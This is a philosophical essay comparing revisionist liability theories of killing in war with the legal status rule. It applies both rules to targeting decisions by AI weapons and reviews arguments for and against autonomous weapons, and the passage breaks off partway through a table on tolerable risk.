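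In war, these limits protect soldiers as well as civilians. During the 1991 war against Iraq, the coalition faced both the Republican Guard, who were elite, well-paid volunteers, and conscripts whom the regime had forced into the desert by threatening them and their families. McMahan regards both groups as liable because they were defending the conquest of Kuwait, but he thinks coalition troops may have had to take greater risks to spare the conscripts. His wide proportionality test also counts harm to soldiers who are not liable at all, along with harm to civilians, while the legal test leaves those soldiers out.

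### How responsible must a person be?

According to Lazar in *The Morality and Law of War*, revisionist theories make a person's liability depend mainly on whether they are responsible for contributing to a threat of unjustified harm. Revisionists disagree about how much responsibility and how much contribution liability requires.

McMahan has changed his mind about responsibility. In the early 1990s he held that only people who are culpable, or to blame, for a threat are liable to be killed. Many soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are not to blame, so he conceded that it might be impossible in practice to fight a just war. He now requires much less. A person is responsible enough if he is capable of rational choice and voluntarily does something that he could have known might contribute to an unjustified threat. Hardly anyone fails to meet this standard. As exceptions, Barry and Christie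 mention a person fired from a cannon at others and a person controlled like an automaton.

McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, explains why even slight responsibility can make someone liable to be killed. He imagines two people, one of whom is bound to die. They are alike except that one of them permissibly chose to run a tiny risk of endangering others and, through bad luck, now threatens the other's life. McMahan thinks the person who took the risk is liable, because nothing else distinguishes the two. He admits that death seems far out of proportion to such slight responsibility. He replies that it would be disproportionate as a punishment, but the question is only who should suffer a harm that somebody has to suffer.

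Barry and Christie reject this low bar and hold that combatants who are not culpable are not liable to attack, even on the unjust side. On their view, a conscript who reasonably believes his government's lies may have the same moral status as the defender he is fighting, so moral equality holds between some soldiers but not all. Lazar also doubts that bare responsibility separates the two sides, because the defender also made voluntary choices that led to the confrontation. McMahan's argument is most convincing when two people differ only in responsibility, and he accepts that other differences could outweigh a slight difference in responsibility.

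A separate disagreement is about whether soldiers must contribute to a threat to be liable. Saba Bazargan, a collectivist critic of moral equality, worries that many soldiers on the unjust side contribute nothing. He argues that they can still be liable as accomplices because they intend to play their part in a joint project, provided that killing them helps to avert the threats their comrades pose. McMahan, by contrast, insists that liability depends on what each person does. He thinks that treating people as liable because they belong to an army makes the same error as a terrorist who thinks people are liable because they are Israeli Jews. *Duty and Liability* (2012) contends that McMahan's responsibility condition is too restrictive, both for liability in general and for liability to be killed.

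Cécile Fabre, Helen Frowe and David Rodin are also revisionists. Lazar groups Fabre and Rodin with McMahan as philosophers who base liability on responsibility for contributing to unjustified harm. Rodin also criticises the analogy between a state's right of self-defence and a person's. When states fight, individuals die, and an attacker must justify killing them in light of their individual rights. Fabre extends the idea of contribution further into civilian life, arguing that people who produce goods for an army, including some non-military goods, can contribute to threats against particular lives. Fabre and Frowe separate the morality of war from its law, and Fabre thinks a law favouring the just side would be impossible to enforce because nobody could settle who was liable.

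### Lazar's responsibility dilemma

Most revisionists want to say that some wars are permissible and that soldiers should almost never target civilians. Lazar argues that they cannot have both:

1. In most wars, many soldiers and many civilians on the unjust side are about equally responsible for contributions of about the same size.
2. If slight responsibility for a small contribution is enough for liability, many of these civilians are liable.
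3. If it is not enough, many of these soldiers are not liable, and their opponents cannot tell which ones.
4. So revisionists must either permit attacks on many civilians or accept that even a just war involves too much wrongful killing for anyone to fight it.

Lazar calls the view that war could be permissible in theory but never is in practice "contingent pacifism".

Lazar's evidence for the first premise starts with soldiers who do little fighting. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but carries only sixty to eighty aircraft, so most of the crew never attack anyone. The American brigadier general S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of the Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons in the Second World War did so. Critics have attacked Marshall's methods, but Lazar cites other writers who also found that most soldiers are reluctant to kill.

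Many soldiers also have good excuses. Iraqi conscripts in both Gulf wars faced the death penalty for desertion. An ordinary recruit often cannot check the case for a war, because the government keeps the relevant intelligence secret and even experts disagree about when a humanitarian intervention is just. Lazar adds that people may reasonably demand less proof when their families are in danger. This could excuse an honest mistake, but it would not justify fighting for a cause they knew to be unjust.

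Civilians can also contribute to a war by voting and paying taxes, and Lazar notes that up to a quarter of the population of a modern industrial country works in war-related industries. A maths teacher may give a future gunner the skills he needs. If a cook on an aircraft carrier contributes enough to be liable, it is hard to see why none of these civilians do.

### McMahan's replies

McMahan answers that soldiers and civilians create very different risks. Soldiers who go armed into a war zone are prepared to kill rather than let the enemy kill them or their comrades, and there is a good chance that they will have to. If they get through the war without hurting anyone, it is by luck. The carrier's aircraft could not fly without many of its support crew. Soldiers also know that they may have to kill, so they have a strong duty to find out whether their war is just.

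McMahan compares most civilians to ordinary drivers, who endanger a pedestrian slightly, and most soldiers to a driver who is looking for that pedestrian to run him over. A civilian's vote almost never affects whether a war takes place. Taxes are compulsory and pay for many worthwhile things, and failing to protest contributes nothing to the fighting.

McMahan also argues that killing civilians rarely helps to stop the threat, and that a person whose death would achieve nothing cannot be liable to be killed. Killing civilians might end a war by terrorising the survivors into surrender, but he suspects that only people who are seriously to blame may be killed for that purpose. He accepts, however, that some civilians are liable. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organise a coup in Guatemala, and McMahan thinks attacking them would have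 been permissible in principle if it would have prevented the coup as effectively as attacking soldiers.

The case is harder if killing thousands of slightly responsible civilians really would stop an unjust war. McMahan thinks the numbers matter here, and he tentatively suggests why. Suppose a slightly responsible person will paralyse someone unless the victim paralyses him first. If she could leave him the use of his arms by losing one of her own fingers, she should do so. When they cannot share the harm in this way, he suffers more than his fair share. With enough such people, the combined unfairness may outweigh the defender's claim. This unfairness does not arise with fully culpable attackers, so a person may kill a thousand of them in self-defence if she has to.

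These replies work well for voters and taxpayers but less well for munitions workers, whom the status rule protects even though they may contribute more to the fighting than many soldiers do.

McMahan also has to explain how a just army can fight when some enemy soldiers are not liable. He thinks that soldiers who reasonably believe that about 95 per cent of the enemy are liable may be justified, given what they know, in shooting an enemy about whom they know nothing else. A harmless soldier has chosen to look dangerous by appearing in uniform in a war zone. McMahan compares him to a practical joker who pretends he is about to murder someone, without realising that his victim is armed. If the victim shoots him, the joker bears most of the responsibility. Harmless soldiers also draw fire away from dangerous ones, a point McMahan takes from Fabre and Frowe.

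Finally, McMahan argues that killing them need not count as intentionally killing the innocent. In one example, a helicopter crew shoots a hundred people in enemy uniform, one by one, knowing that one of them is a civilian whom the enemy has forced to wear the uniform. The crew members intend to kill each person they aim at, but McMahan holds that they make a reasonable mistake about who the civilian is, and that the civilian's death resembles a side effect of killing the others.

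Lazar had already rejected two of these arguments. Harmless soldiers draw fire only because the other side shoots at them, so drawing fire cannot justify shooting them. A soldier who aims at a man's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill him, whether or not the man turns out to be liable. Lazar seems right on both points. McMahan's comparison with the joker is stronger, but it fits a volunteer much better than a conscript who had no real choice about wearing the uniform. The 95 per cent figure is only a supposition, and McMahan gives no way to measure the true figure in any war.

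Lazar also objects that McMahan criticises Walzer for generalising about all soldiers, then generalises about half of them. A just army that followed McMahan's advice would still mostly choose its targets by uniform, as the status rule allows. The advice would make a much larger difference to soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, who could attack hardly anyone.

### Why McMahan would keep the present law for now

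McMahan does not want states to write his moral theory into law under present conditions. He thinks the law should continue to let soldiers on both sides attack each other, even though this permits unjust combatants to kill innocent people.

In *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles*, McMahan gives uncertainty as the main reason for the law to permit soldiers on both sides to fight. Like Shue, Dill and Waldron, he expects most unjust combatants to believe they are in the right, and therefore to claim any permission the law reserved for the just side. Even those who suspect they are in the wrong tend to fight anyway, and no court has the authority and reliability to correct them during the war. A law that forbade both sides to attack soldiers would be no better, since aggressors would ignore it and their victims would lose the legal right to defend themselves.

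Incentives support the same conclusion. In *Licensed to Kill*, Otsuka (2011) reports McMahan's worry that soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would be less willing to surrender. Victors would also probably punish the losers, whichever side had been in the right.

McMahan defends the complete legal ban on attacking civilians on similar grounds, although he thinks such attacks are occasionally permissible in principle. He compares it to a ban on private guns, which would sometimes leave an innocent person unable to defend herself but, if well enforced by the authorities, would make innocent people safer overall. The law on prisoners also gives more protection than his moral theory does. He thinks a small unit deep in enemy territory that can neither guard its prisoners nor safely release them could be morally permitted to kill them if they are unjust combatants, but not if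 they are just ones. He still supports rules that protect both kinds of prisoner.

Michael Otsuka, who is sympathetic to much of McMahan's theory, thinks McMahan concedes more than he admits by defending the law this way. If the law is morally justified in permitting unjust combatants to kill, they differ from a murderer who shoots a police officer. Otsuka argues that this explains why the Allies should not have tried ordinary German soldiers for homicide after 1945, even if trials would have deterred future aggression. McMahan replies that nobody should punish people who have not broken the law, but that the law permits the killing for practical reasons, which do not make it right. Otsuka accepts that a justified legal permission can leave the victim wronged. For example, if a court convicts an innocent person after a fair trial, the state still owes him an apology and perhaps compensation.

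Rodin asks McMahan how a morality based on rights could support a law that allows people to violate those rights. McMahan answers that such a law only creates conditions in which people will commit fewer serious wrongs, which he says is different from committing one murder to prevent several others. He admits that this answer needs more argument.

Lazar sets out McMahan's view of what soldiers should do when law and morality conflict. They must not carry out a killing that is legal but morally wrong, and they should obey the law when it forbids a killing that is morally permissible. This comes close to the combined rule, under which an attack must pass both the status rule and the liability rule. But McMahan makes an exception for morally required acts, which soldiers should do even if the law forbids them. Lazar thinks this exception could be large, because soldiers have duties to protect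 their comrades, and killing a liable civilian might sometimes be the only way to do so. He also points out that legal permission does not resolve the responsibility dilemma for a just army, because if shooting a blameless conscript is morally wrong, it is still wrong when the law permits it.

McMahan hopes that the gap between law and morality will narrow. He proposes an impartial international court that would rule on whether wars are just, preferably before or during the fighting. If the court became about as reliable as a domestic criminal court, states might be able to outlaw fighting in an unjust war. Keeping it impartial would be difficult, and soldiers would still face conflicts between its rulings, their own country's laws and their own judgment. But McMahan regards moral equality as a concession to the current limits on what people can know and what institutions can do. As these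 limits disappear, he writes, the reasons for following some of Walzer's central principles "will diminish and, perhaps, disappear".

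## When do the two views give opposite instructions?

Suppose a state invades its neighbour without a just cause, and both armies use the same targeting AI. Between them, the two systems observe five people:

- a conscript in the invading army, asleep in barracks, who believes his government's lie that the neighbour attacked first
- a volunteer defender at the front
- a cook in the invading army
- a civilian engineer who designs the invader's missiles, knowing what they are for and that the war is unjust
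- an officer walking towards enemy lines with his hands up

Each AI considers attacking only people on the enemy side, so the defenders' AI assesses the conscript, the cook and the engineer, and the invader's AI assesses the volunteer. The officer could belong to either army. The table assumes that the AI has all these facts, which a real system would not have.

The liability rule has two columns because revisionists disagree about how much responsibility makes a person liable. A small voluntary contribution to an unjust war is enough under the low bar, while the high bar requires a large contribution, heavy responsibility, or both.

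| Person | Whose AI decides? | May it attack under the status rule? | Liability rule, low bar | Liability rule, high bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping conscript | Defenders' | Yes | Yes, if his death would help to stop the invasion and nothing milder would do | No |
| Army cook | Defenders' | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |
| Missile engineer | Defenders' | No, though some lawyers would make exceptions | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
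| Volunteer defender | Invader's | Yes | No | No |
| Surrendering officer | Either | No | No | No |

The officer is the only case on which all three rules agree. The law protects him because he is *hors de combat*. The liability rule also protects him, because killing him would not stop any threat, and if he is a defender, he was probably never liable.

### Soldiers whom only the law lets the AI attack

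The conscript and the cook are lawful targets because they belong to the invader's armed forces. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US Military Academy, makes this point about scientists in uniform in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The enemy may attack them "around the clock" regardless of their duties, even when they are asleep, unless they are out of the fight.

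Under the low bar, the conscript is liable because he went along with the war when he could have questioned it. But his government deceived him, so he bears little responsibility, and the defenders may have to take some risks to spare him, as McMahan thought about Iraqi conscripts in 1991. Under the high bar, he is not liable at all, because he is not to blame for his mistake and has not yet hurt anyone.

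The cook is liable under the low bar because he chose to serve and his meals keep other soldiers fighting. His contribution is probably too small to meet the high bar. The table includes "probably" because a theory based only on blame would make an enthusiastic cook liable.

The law can also permit attacks on civilians who have little or no responsibility for what they do. According to *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Melzer's 2009 guidance for the ICRC, civilians forced to take part in the fighting may lose their protection while they do so. So may children below the legal age of recruitment. The guidance makes exceptions only for extreme cases, such as a driver who doesn't know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. The liability rule would protect more of these people. Lazar's example is a child soldier who is out of his mind on drugs and has a gun to his head. He poses a threat,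 but he might not be liable.

A state could make its AI spare all these people without breaking the law, because the law never requires an attack. But the defenders might suffer heavily as a result. The conscript will wake up and may go to the front, and if most of the invading army is like him, an AI with a high bar for attacking would refuse most of its targets while the invasion continued.

The volunteer's case is different because neither version of the liability rule allows the invader's AI to attack him or the defenders' own conscripts, cooks and generals. McMahan (2006) argues in *Morality, Law, and the Relation Between Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello* that attacks that promote an unjust cause cannot be discriminate. An invader's AI that followed the liability rule and correctly identified the war as unjust would therefore refuse almost every attack the law permits, with rare exceptions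 such as stopping a massacre.

Some lawyers would bring the reasons for a war into the legal test for each target. Robert Kolb, a law professor at the University of Geneva, describes this trend in the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* (2026). Under this approach, a state acting in self-defence may attack only military targets connected with the force it is trying to repel. In 2003 the International Court of Justice applied a test of this kind to American attacks on Iranian oil platforms and found that the United States had not shown the attacks were necessary for self-defence.

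Kolb thinks this extra test matters mostly after limited incidents. A border skirmish does not entitle a state to bomb bases at the other end of its neighbour's territory. After a full invasion it hardly applies, so Ukraine may attack military targets in the far east of Russia. The test would therefore not protect the sleeping conscript or the cook.

### Deaths as a side effect

The two views also count side-effect deaths differently. Suppose the defenders' AI estimates that a strike on an ammunition depot would kill three sleeping conscripts, four civilian munitions workers and two children who live next door. Under the legal test, the AI weighs the six civilian deaths against the military advantage and does not count the conscripts.

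Under the low bar, the conscripts and the workers are probably all liable, so wide proportionality covers only the two children. Narrow proportionality would still limit what the defenders could do to the other seven, but less strictly. Under the high bar, perhaps none of the nine is liable, and the AI would have to count them all. The liability rule can therefore be stricter or looser than the law. Lazar notes that the law requires soldiers to take care to spare civilians who are liable on some revisionist views, even at greater risk to themselves.

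Now suppose the depot belongs to the defenders and the invader's AI is planning the strike. The legal test gives the same answer as before, because it compares the civilian deaths with the military advantage, regardless of what the advantage is for. Morally, however, achieving an unjust aim has no value to weigh against those deaths. Lazar gives the example of Islamic State's capture of Mosul, which he says was not worth any innocent deaths.

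Lazar calls this the simplest and most telling objection to the moral equality of combatants. If the objection is right, most of what an invading army does is wrong. The exceptions are attacks that achieve some good other than the invasion's own aims.

### Civilians whom only the law protects

The engineer is the only person in the table whom the law protects but the liability rule may expose to attack. The ICRC treats weapons design as indirect participation in hostilities, so he keeps his civilian immunity. But he knowingly makes a large contribution to an unjust war, which makes him liable under either bar if killing him would help to stop it. His death would not stop the launch of missiles that the factory has already built. If killing him would still help to stop the war, an AI with a high bar would spare the soldier asleep in barracks and attack the engineer at his desk, although the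 law allows an attack only on the soldier.

Lawyers disagree about whether civilian immunity covers every weapons designer. In June 2025 Israel killed scientists working on Iran's nuclear programme. A legal justification of the operation in JUSTICE treats them as direct participants in hostilities, on the ground that they were using exceptional expertise to develop and assemble nuclear weapons for use against Israel. In the Lieber Institute article, Schmitt recalls being one of the ICRC's experts who had doubts about protecting nuclear scientists. Another of the experts, the American military lawyer Hays Parks, thought that people whose work is critical to military success are "civilians in name and garb only".

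Schmitt would ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. He leans towards considering the Israeli attacks lawful, although he says he lacks the facts to be sure. His test might also cover a few leading missile designers. It still differs from the liability rule, because Schmitt thinks that a scientist whom the government forces to build a bomb is a direct participant, while a revisionist would consider the coercion before deciding whether the scientist was liable.

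Programming an AI to treat some civilians as liable to attack is more dangerous than programming it to spare soldiers who are not liable. If it wrongly classifies a civilian as liable, it kills someone the law protects, whereas the same mistake about a soldier kills someone the law would have let it kill anyway.

If a little responsibility is enough to make someone a legitimate target, many civilians could be at risk. Lazar argues that soldiers could then plausibly claim to be discriminating enough if they attacked any adult on the enemy side. People already reason this way. Some argue that Gaza has no innocent civilians because Palestinians elected Hamas, and terrorists argue that Western citizens are responsible for their governments' foreign policy.

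The invader would also misuse the liability rule. An AI that judges liability needs information about which side has a just cause, and the invading government will tell it that the invader does. The AI would then treat the defenders' engineers as liable and, if the bar for liability is low, perhaps many other civilians too. The status rule doesn't require any information about the cause of the war, so a lie about the cause cannot remove anyone's protection.

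McMahan has the same worry about human soldiers, which is one reason he defends the legal ban on attacking civilians. He thinks even a tightly limited exception "would be disastrous", because unjust armies would claim it and just armies would be tempted to use it too freely.

Other leading revisionists also support legal immunity for civilians. Fabre and Frowe do so for practical reasons. Rodin wants the law to follow the liability rule closely, and he thinks the rule itself might support this immunity.

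Lazar doubts that soldiers have a strong enough reason to obey such a law when killing a liable civilian would save their comrades. McMahan suggests that soldiers should trust the law because it is hard to reflect well on morality in war, and that one side's breaches encourage others. Lazar replies that McMahan lets soldiers break the law when morality requires it, so they have to reflect anyway, and that a secret killing would not encourage anyone. These are good objections to McMahan's account of why soldiers should obey the law, but they do not weaken his case for having the law, which rests on how armies would behave without it.

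### Must soldiers capture an enemy when they safely can?

The disagreement over the conscript and the cook would shrink if the law required soldiers to capture enemies whom they can safely capture. Section IX of the ICRC guidance moves toward such a rule by limiting force against lawful targets to what is militarily necessary. Melzer derives this limit from the general principles of military necessity and humanity, because no specific treaty rule settles how much force soldiers may use against a lawful target. He cites Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, who held that soldiers should not wound an enemy when capturing him is enough, or kill him when wounding him is enough.

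Melzer expects the limit to make little difference in large battles and to matter mostly where an army controls the area, as in his example of the civilian phoning from a restaurant. Parks disputed this part of the guidance in a reply subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect".

Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, defends a similar limit but finds it in the text of Additional Protocol I. He argues that Article 35's ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering covers killing an enemy when there is manifestly no need to. He also reads Article 41 as protecting fighters who are completely defenceless and at their enemies' mercy, even if they have not surrendered.

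Goodman illustrates his rule with two examples. In the first, special forces find an enemy commander in the shower, unaware of them, with his back turned, and shoot him in the head although they could easily seize him. In the second, a fighter hides at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no food or rope. The soldiers above are in no hurry, but they drop three grenades on him without trying to coax him out. Goodman's rule would not require troops to endanger themselves to take a prisoner, but it would forbid a government from killing someone merely because holding him would be diplomatically awkward.

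*A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture*, a 2013 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, disputes Goodman's evidence. It argues that one of the writers he relies on was discussing weapons that make death inevitable, not the choice to kill someone instead of capturing him.

Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, reject any duty to use the least harmful means against combatants. Three of the four are former US Army lawyers. They hold that an enemy fighter remains a target until he surrenders, is captured, or is disabled by wounds or sickness, and that it is up to him to surrender. They note that Additional Protocol I, which they regard as the most humanitarian treaty on the subject, contains no such duty. They also argue that the duty would make soldiers hesitate. The US Army trains soldiers to fire three-round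 bursts at the centre of the body because a soldier who stops to consider something gentler may die. They accept that the present rule lets soldiers kill people who pose little or no threat at that moment.

Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, takes a middle position. He agrees that the law contains no duty to capture, but he would treat fighters as *hors de combat* once their enemies have effectively captured them. He expects this to give the same result as Goodman's rule in many cases, presumably including the commander in the shower.

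The critics have the stronger case about the treaty text, since no article states a duty to capture. The two sides disagree less in practice, because nobody at the ICRC's meetings defended killing an enemy where there was manifestly no military need. They mostly dispute cases in which capture looks possible but might go wrong.

Goodman's rule would require the defenders' troops to disarm the conscript if they had surrounded the barracks and could do so without risk. It would rarely save him from a drone, which cannot take prisoners, unless troops were close enough to capture him instead. Blum, in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, would also add a test of threat to the test of status, so that soldiers who pose no real threat would be safe from direct attack. This would probably protect the cook, and perhaps the conscript while he slept.

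None of these proposals would help the volunteer at the front, who is armed and dangerous to the invaders. They depend on threat and military need, not on responsibility or the justice of the war, so both armies could build any of them into their AI without agreeing about who started the war.

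## Do the reasons for treating soldiers alike apply to machines?

The present law lets soldiers on both sides shoot. Its defenders, including revisionists like McMahan who accept it only for now, justify this partly on the grounds that soldiers are frightened and badly informed, and that many fight because their governments force them to. An autonomous weapon feels no fear and has no life of its own to defend. In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) concludes that the law of armed conflict is too weak a test for such weapons, because a weapon could obey it perfectly and still kill wrongly on a massive scale.

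### The case for a stricter test

Eggert, a philosopher, uses Russia's invasion of Ukraine as her example. The law allows Russian soldiers to shoot Ukrainians who are defending their country, and to kill civilians as a proportionate side effect. She calls this morally absurd but thinks there are good reasons for the law to permit it. People often cannot be certain which side is just. Soldiers in battle can rarely tell who has a right not to be killed, and they have little chance to think about it. Some fight under duress, and some Russian soldiers believed they were going to free Ukraine from "fascist monsters". Many soldiers on the unjust side are therefore not to blame, and it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their lives.

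Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. The law lets soldiers kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life.
2. The law is justified in doing so because of the conditions in which human soldiers act.
3. Machines never act in those conditions, and they can be neither innocent nor guilty.
4. So this justification does not cover killing by machines.
5. So a machine's ability to follow the law does not show that anyone may morally use it to kill.

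A revisionist would ask whether a machine can spare people who have a right not to be harmed. Human control does not guarantee that it can, because even if a supervisor makes sure that the machine kills only lawful targets, some of those targets will be innocent.

Eggert considers the objection that an autonomous weapon is only a weapon, deployed by people who may honestly believe that their cause is just. If the law rightly lets them use rifles, it is unclear why it should not let them use robots. She replies that we must know what harm a machine may justly inflict before we can say how people may justly use it. But this assumes that harm by machines needs its own principles, which the objector denies. A fairer test of her argument is whether each of the law's reasons for treating soldiers alike, taken separately, still applies to the people who build and send the machine.

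### Ignorance

Sending machines instead of soldiers does not settle which side is in the right, and both governments would still claim any permission the law reserved for the just side. So not knowing which side is just is still a good reason to give both the same rule.

But a rule that is the same for both sides could still be strict. A law that forbade all machines to attack people would avoid McMahan's objection to forbidding all soldiers to fight, because the victims of aggression could still lawfully defend themselves with soldiers. They might still suffer badly if the aggressor broke the law, or if they had too few soldiers to defend themselves without machines. These serious objections concern military need rather than ignorance.

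Soldiers are also ignorant about the particular people they meet. A soldier who sees a man holding something long and thin may have a second to decide, and may die if he waits. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that designers can make robots accept more danger to be surer of their targets. A state that programs a robot to fire as hastily as a frightened soldier cannot use the soldier's fear as an excuse. But waiting helps with only some kinds of ignorance. It may reveal that the man is holding an umbrella, but not that he is a conscript who believes his government's lies.

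### Duress and deception

Nobody can threaten a machine with prison or persuade it that it is liberating anyone, but the person who launches it may still have a good excuse. A conscript ordered to launch a drone is no more to blame than one ordered to fire a howitzer.

An autonomous weapon moves much of the decision about what to attack away from the conscript. Other people decided what the weapon will treat as a target, probably months earlier and with time to take advice. Ministers, procurement officials and engineers can be wrong about a war, but they rarely act under duress. This is the most convincing part of Eggert's case, and it holds even if the weapon is only a tool, because it concerns the people who set the weapon's rules. Their best excuse is that they often work in peacetime and cannot know which war the weapon will be used in.

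### Fairness to people in danger

A machine has no life of its own to defend, but it may be protecting soldiers who do. If an automatic gun guards a trench, the soldiers inside have as much at stake as if they were firing it themselves. But if an invader's drone flies forty kilometres to bomb a barracks, its operators would be safe if they did nothing, so they cannot argue that making them hold their fire is unfair. They could argue only that the soldiers in the barracks might later kill their comrades.

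The same is true of a crew that launches a cruise missile, and the law also lets them fire, so Eggert's argument does not distinguish machines from missiles on this point. Either fairness to people in danger was never the main reason for the legal permission, or long-range attacks by humans also need a better defence.

### Reciprocity

Traditionalists also appeal to reciprocity, meaning that each side's soldiers are open to attack by the other's. This holds whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. If both armies have autonomous weapons, soldiers on each side face them.

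If only one army has such machines, its soldiers can kill without exposing themselves. The legal scholar Paul Kahn thinks combatants may injure each other only while both are at risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think other philosophers have answered him convincingly. On his view, much existing use of air power would also be wrong. The contract defence of moral equality has a more specific problem, because it works only if no state can expect the rules to favour another state. A rule that lets machines kill soldiers favours states that can afford the machines, and everyone knows roughly which states those are.

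### What a stricter law might look like

Eggert does not take a final position on banning autonomous weapons, but she describes several ways to regulate them. One is to have two bodies of law. Soldiers would keep the present rules, while machines could harm only people overwhelmingly likely to be liable. But separate laws for separate weapons seem to her "impossibly impracticable", and lawyers would have to define autonomy, distinguish its degrees and find out who was liable.

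She is more attracted to giving human rights law a larger role in war generally. It protects individuals better than the law of armed conflict does, and it covers policing and counterterrorism, where states may use the same machines. But lawyers disagree fiercely about how the two bodies of law relate. Until they agree on a framework that protects individual rights, states could let machines target only property, not people, as some current proposals would. Or they could limit machines to non-lethal force, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind.

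The property rule is by far the easiest to apply, because nobody has to judge who is liable. But it would still allow a lot of killing. A machine that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, who may be conscripts, so whoever writes the rule would need to decide whether a crewed vehicle counts as property.

### Can a soldier hand his permission to a machine?

Some philosophers reach a stricter conclusion than Eggert's while starting from the moral equality of combatants, which she rejects. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. That is why a tourist has to obey the local police. In war, the same duty requires volunteer soldiers to give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who are protecting their own people. They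 do not give it up completely, since then anyone at all could kill them. The rest of the argument is about who receives the permission:

1. A soldier gives up this right only to enemy combatants who serve a basically just state and follow the rules of war.
2. A person can give up a right only to someone capable of having duties.
3. To have duties, one must understand why a human life matters, which requires valuing one's own life and knowing that it will end.
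4. Machines cannot understand this.
5. So soldiers have not given machines permission to target them.
6. An officer who has permission to target them cannot pass it on to a machine.
7. So an officer who sends a machine to select and kill soldiers wrongs them, even if all of them are lawful targets.

Skerker and colleagues support the sixth step with everyday cases. A client lets her accountant see her financial records, but he may not send them to another firm. An executive may not let his seven-year-old daughter take over his business negotiations. A submarine missile officer differs because he makes the targeting decision himself. He can understand what he is doing to the people he kills, even though he never sees them.

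This would forbid machine attacks that the law of armed conflict permits, and some that Eggert's stricter law would permit too. A liable person has already lost the right not to be killed, so he does not have to give it to anyone. It therefore matters less under the liability rule whether a human or a machine kills him.

| Target | Present law | Eggert's separate law for machines | Skerker and colleagues |
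|---|---|---|---|
| Unstaffed radar station | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer defending his country | Yes | No | No |
| Deceived conscript in the aggressor's army | Yes | Depends how much responsibility liability requires | They leave conscripts aside |
| Career officer who knows his side is the aggressor | Yes | Yes, if he is overwhelmingly likely to be liable | No |

*May a sophisticated autonomous weapon attack?*

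Skerker and colleagues discuss a dilemma for the argument. If a weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is only a tool, and the officer who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it may be a moral agent that can receive the permission. They concede the point about simple weapons, but reply that a sophisticated machine could follow the rules better than people do merely by seeing more clearly and reacting faster. It would be less likely to mistake a camera for a gun or to fire a moment too late, but it would still not understand why killing matters.

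That answers the second half of the dilemma well, but it makes the concession about simple weapons awkward. Weapons improve gradually, and on this account an improvement can turn a permissible weapon into a forbidden one. Engineers who enabled a homing missile to recognise raised hands would bring it closer to the kind of machine that wrongs everyone it attacks.

Weapons that find their own targets have also existed for decades. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, gives the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew can drop it after a sonar contact, and it then searches for any submarine within range. In barrage fire, gunners shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon likewise only carries out the intentions of the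 people who program and launch it.

The accountant comparison can support either side. The client objects to the second firm because more people will read her records. If the accountant used software to add up the figures, she would probably not feel betrayed. We need to know whether an autonomous weapon is a tool before we can decide which case it resembles more.

The second step is also open to doubt. Skerker and colleagues accept that an army of trained dogs, children or sociopaths would wrong the soldiers it attacked, because none of these can bear duties in the required sense. This implies that a soldier shot by an enemy sociopath in an ordinary battle has a complaint that a comrade shot by an ordinary enemy does not have. Benbaji and Statman's contract theory can avoid this result, because states could agree on rules that let both sides use machines.

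Skerker and colleagues make only a limited claim. They mainly want to explain why so many people find killer robots repugnant, although one of them does not feel that being killed by a robot would be worse than being killed by a terrorist. They do not fully defend moral equality or say whether their objection outweighs the lives that machines might save.

### Is it disrespectful to kill by machine?

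Sparrow tries to explain the same repugnance without relying on moral equality. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat even their enemies as persons, which requires a relationship between attacker and target. If a robot does the killing, nobody decides that this particular person should die, so the relationship is missing.

If the robot is a tool, however, the relationship is between the commander and the victims. Sparrow admits that commanders already kill people they know nothing about. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. He therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared custom. He cites a survey that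 found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and he thinks most people see it as treating human beings like vermin. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty against autonomous weapons.

Simpson and Müller expect the hostility to fade. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first but got used to them, and few people now think artillery is a disrespectful way to kill. Self-checkout is a weak comparison for being hunted by a robot, but the general point that attitudes change still weakens Sparrow's argument, because a convention can ground a prohibition only while people hold it. His argument also gives no reason to prefer the liability rule to the status rule, because if sending a robot after a defender is contemptuous, so is sending one after an aggressor.

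### How much risk may a machine impose?

Simpson and Müller ask the more practical question of how often a machine may kill the wrong person. They borrow the answer from engineering. How reliable a bridge has to be depends on its cost, its benefits and the danger to the public, and they call this required reliability a tolerance level. If a bridge meets that level and an exceptional flood destroys it, nobody is to blame.

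Simpson and Müller argue that some error by robots is tolerable, even though enemy civilians have not agreed to run any risk from them and the robots protect somebody else's soldiers. They use hypothetical policies to explain why. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die.

| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Halves everyone's risk | 20 |
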